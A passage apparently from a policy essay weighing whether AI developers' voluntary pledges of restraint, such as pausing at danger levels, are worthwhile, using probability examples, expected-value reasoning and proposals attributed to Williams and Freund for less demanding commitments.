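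Links between rivals' decisions don't necessarily change the average rate at which developers keep their promises, but they make extreme results more likely. Suppose five developers each have a 20 percent chance of keeping a promise to pause. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that none does is 33 percent. If they always act alike, the chance that all five keep it rises to 20 percent, and the chance that none does rises to 80 percent. Close links therefore help if every developer needs to pause, but hurt if one or two would be enough.

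A low base rate can also be partly self-fulfilling. If developers conclude from past failures that nobody will follow their example of restraint, fewer will try it, and those that have made promises will feel freer to withdraw them. The rate comes from cases in which companies had certain expectations of each other, which a new law or a reliable way to verify a pause could change.

A company may also have good reasons to hold back even if no rival follows. Restraint may prevent some harm directly, as it seems to have done at CVS, where some customers stopped buying cigarettes altogether. It may also influence people other than competitors. Williams and Freund argue that a real pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted action on the problem that makes companies afraid to stop alone. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable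 but justifies going ahead would not have the same effect.

How often other companies follow matters little to a company that only wants to avoid taking part in something. Anthropic didn't need OpenAI to follow when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But such a refusal works only if it covers the harm the company wants to avoid. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how its system had been used. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

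An attempt at restraint that will probably fail can still be worth making if the developer gives up little by trying. If the only benefit is that other companies may follow, restraint is worthwhile when the value of changing the industry, multiplied by the chance of doing so, exceeds what the developer gives up. At a rate of 29 percent, success has to be worth about three and a half times that sacrifice. At 6 percent, it has to be worth about 16 times as much. A framework that takes a few employees several months to write could easily be worthwhile even at the lower rate. An open-ended pause might be too if it greatly reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but that depends on estimates of the risk, and developers and their critics disagree about those far more than they do about pledges.

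Williams and Freund suggest some commitments that demand less of a company. Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a set level of ability. It could keep these promises whatever its competitors did, and outsiders could check them more easily than a promise to stop at a danger level that the company itself defines. But because these promises demand less, they can also achieve less. If rivals copied all of them, every developer would have a better-staffed safety team, but none would have agreed to stop.
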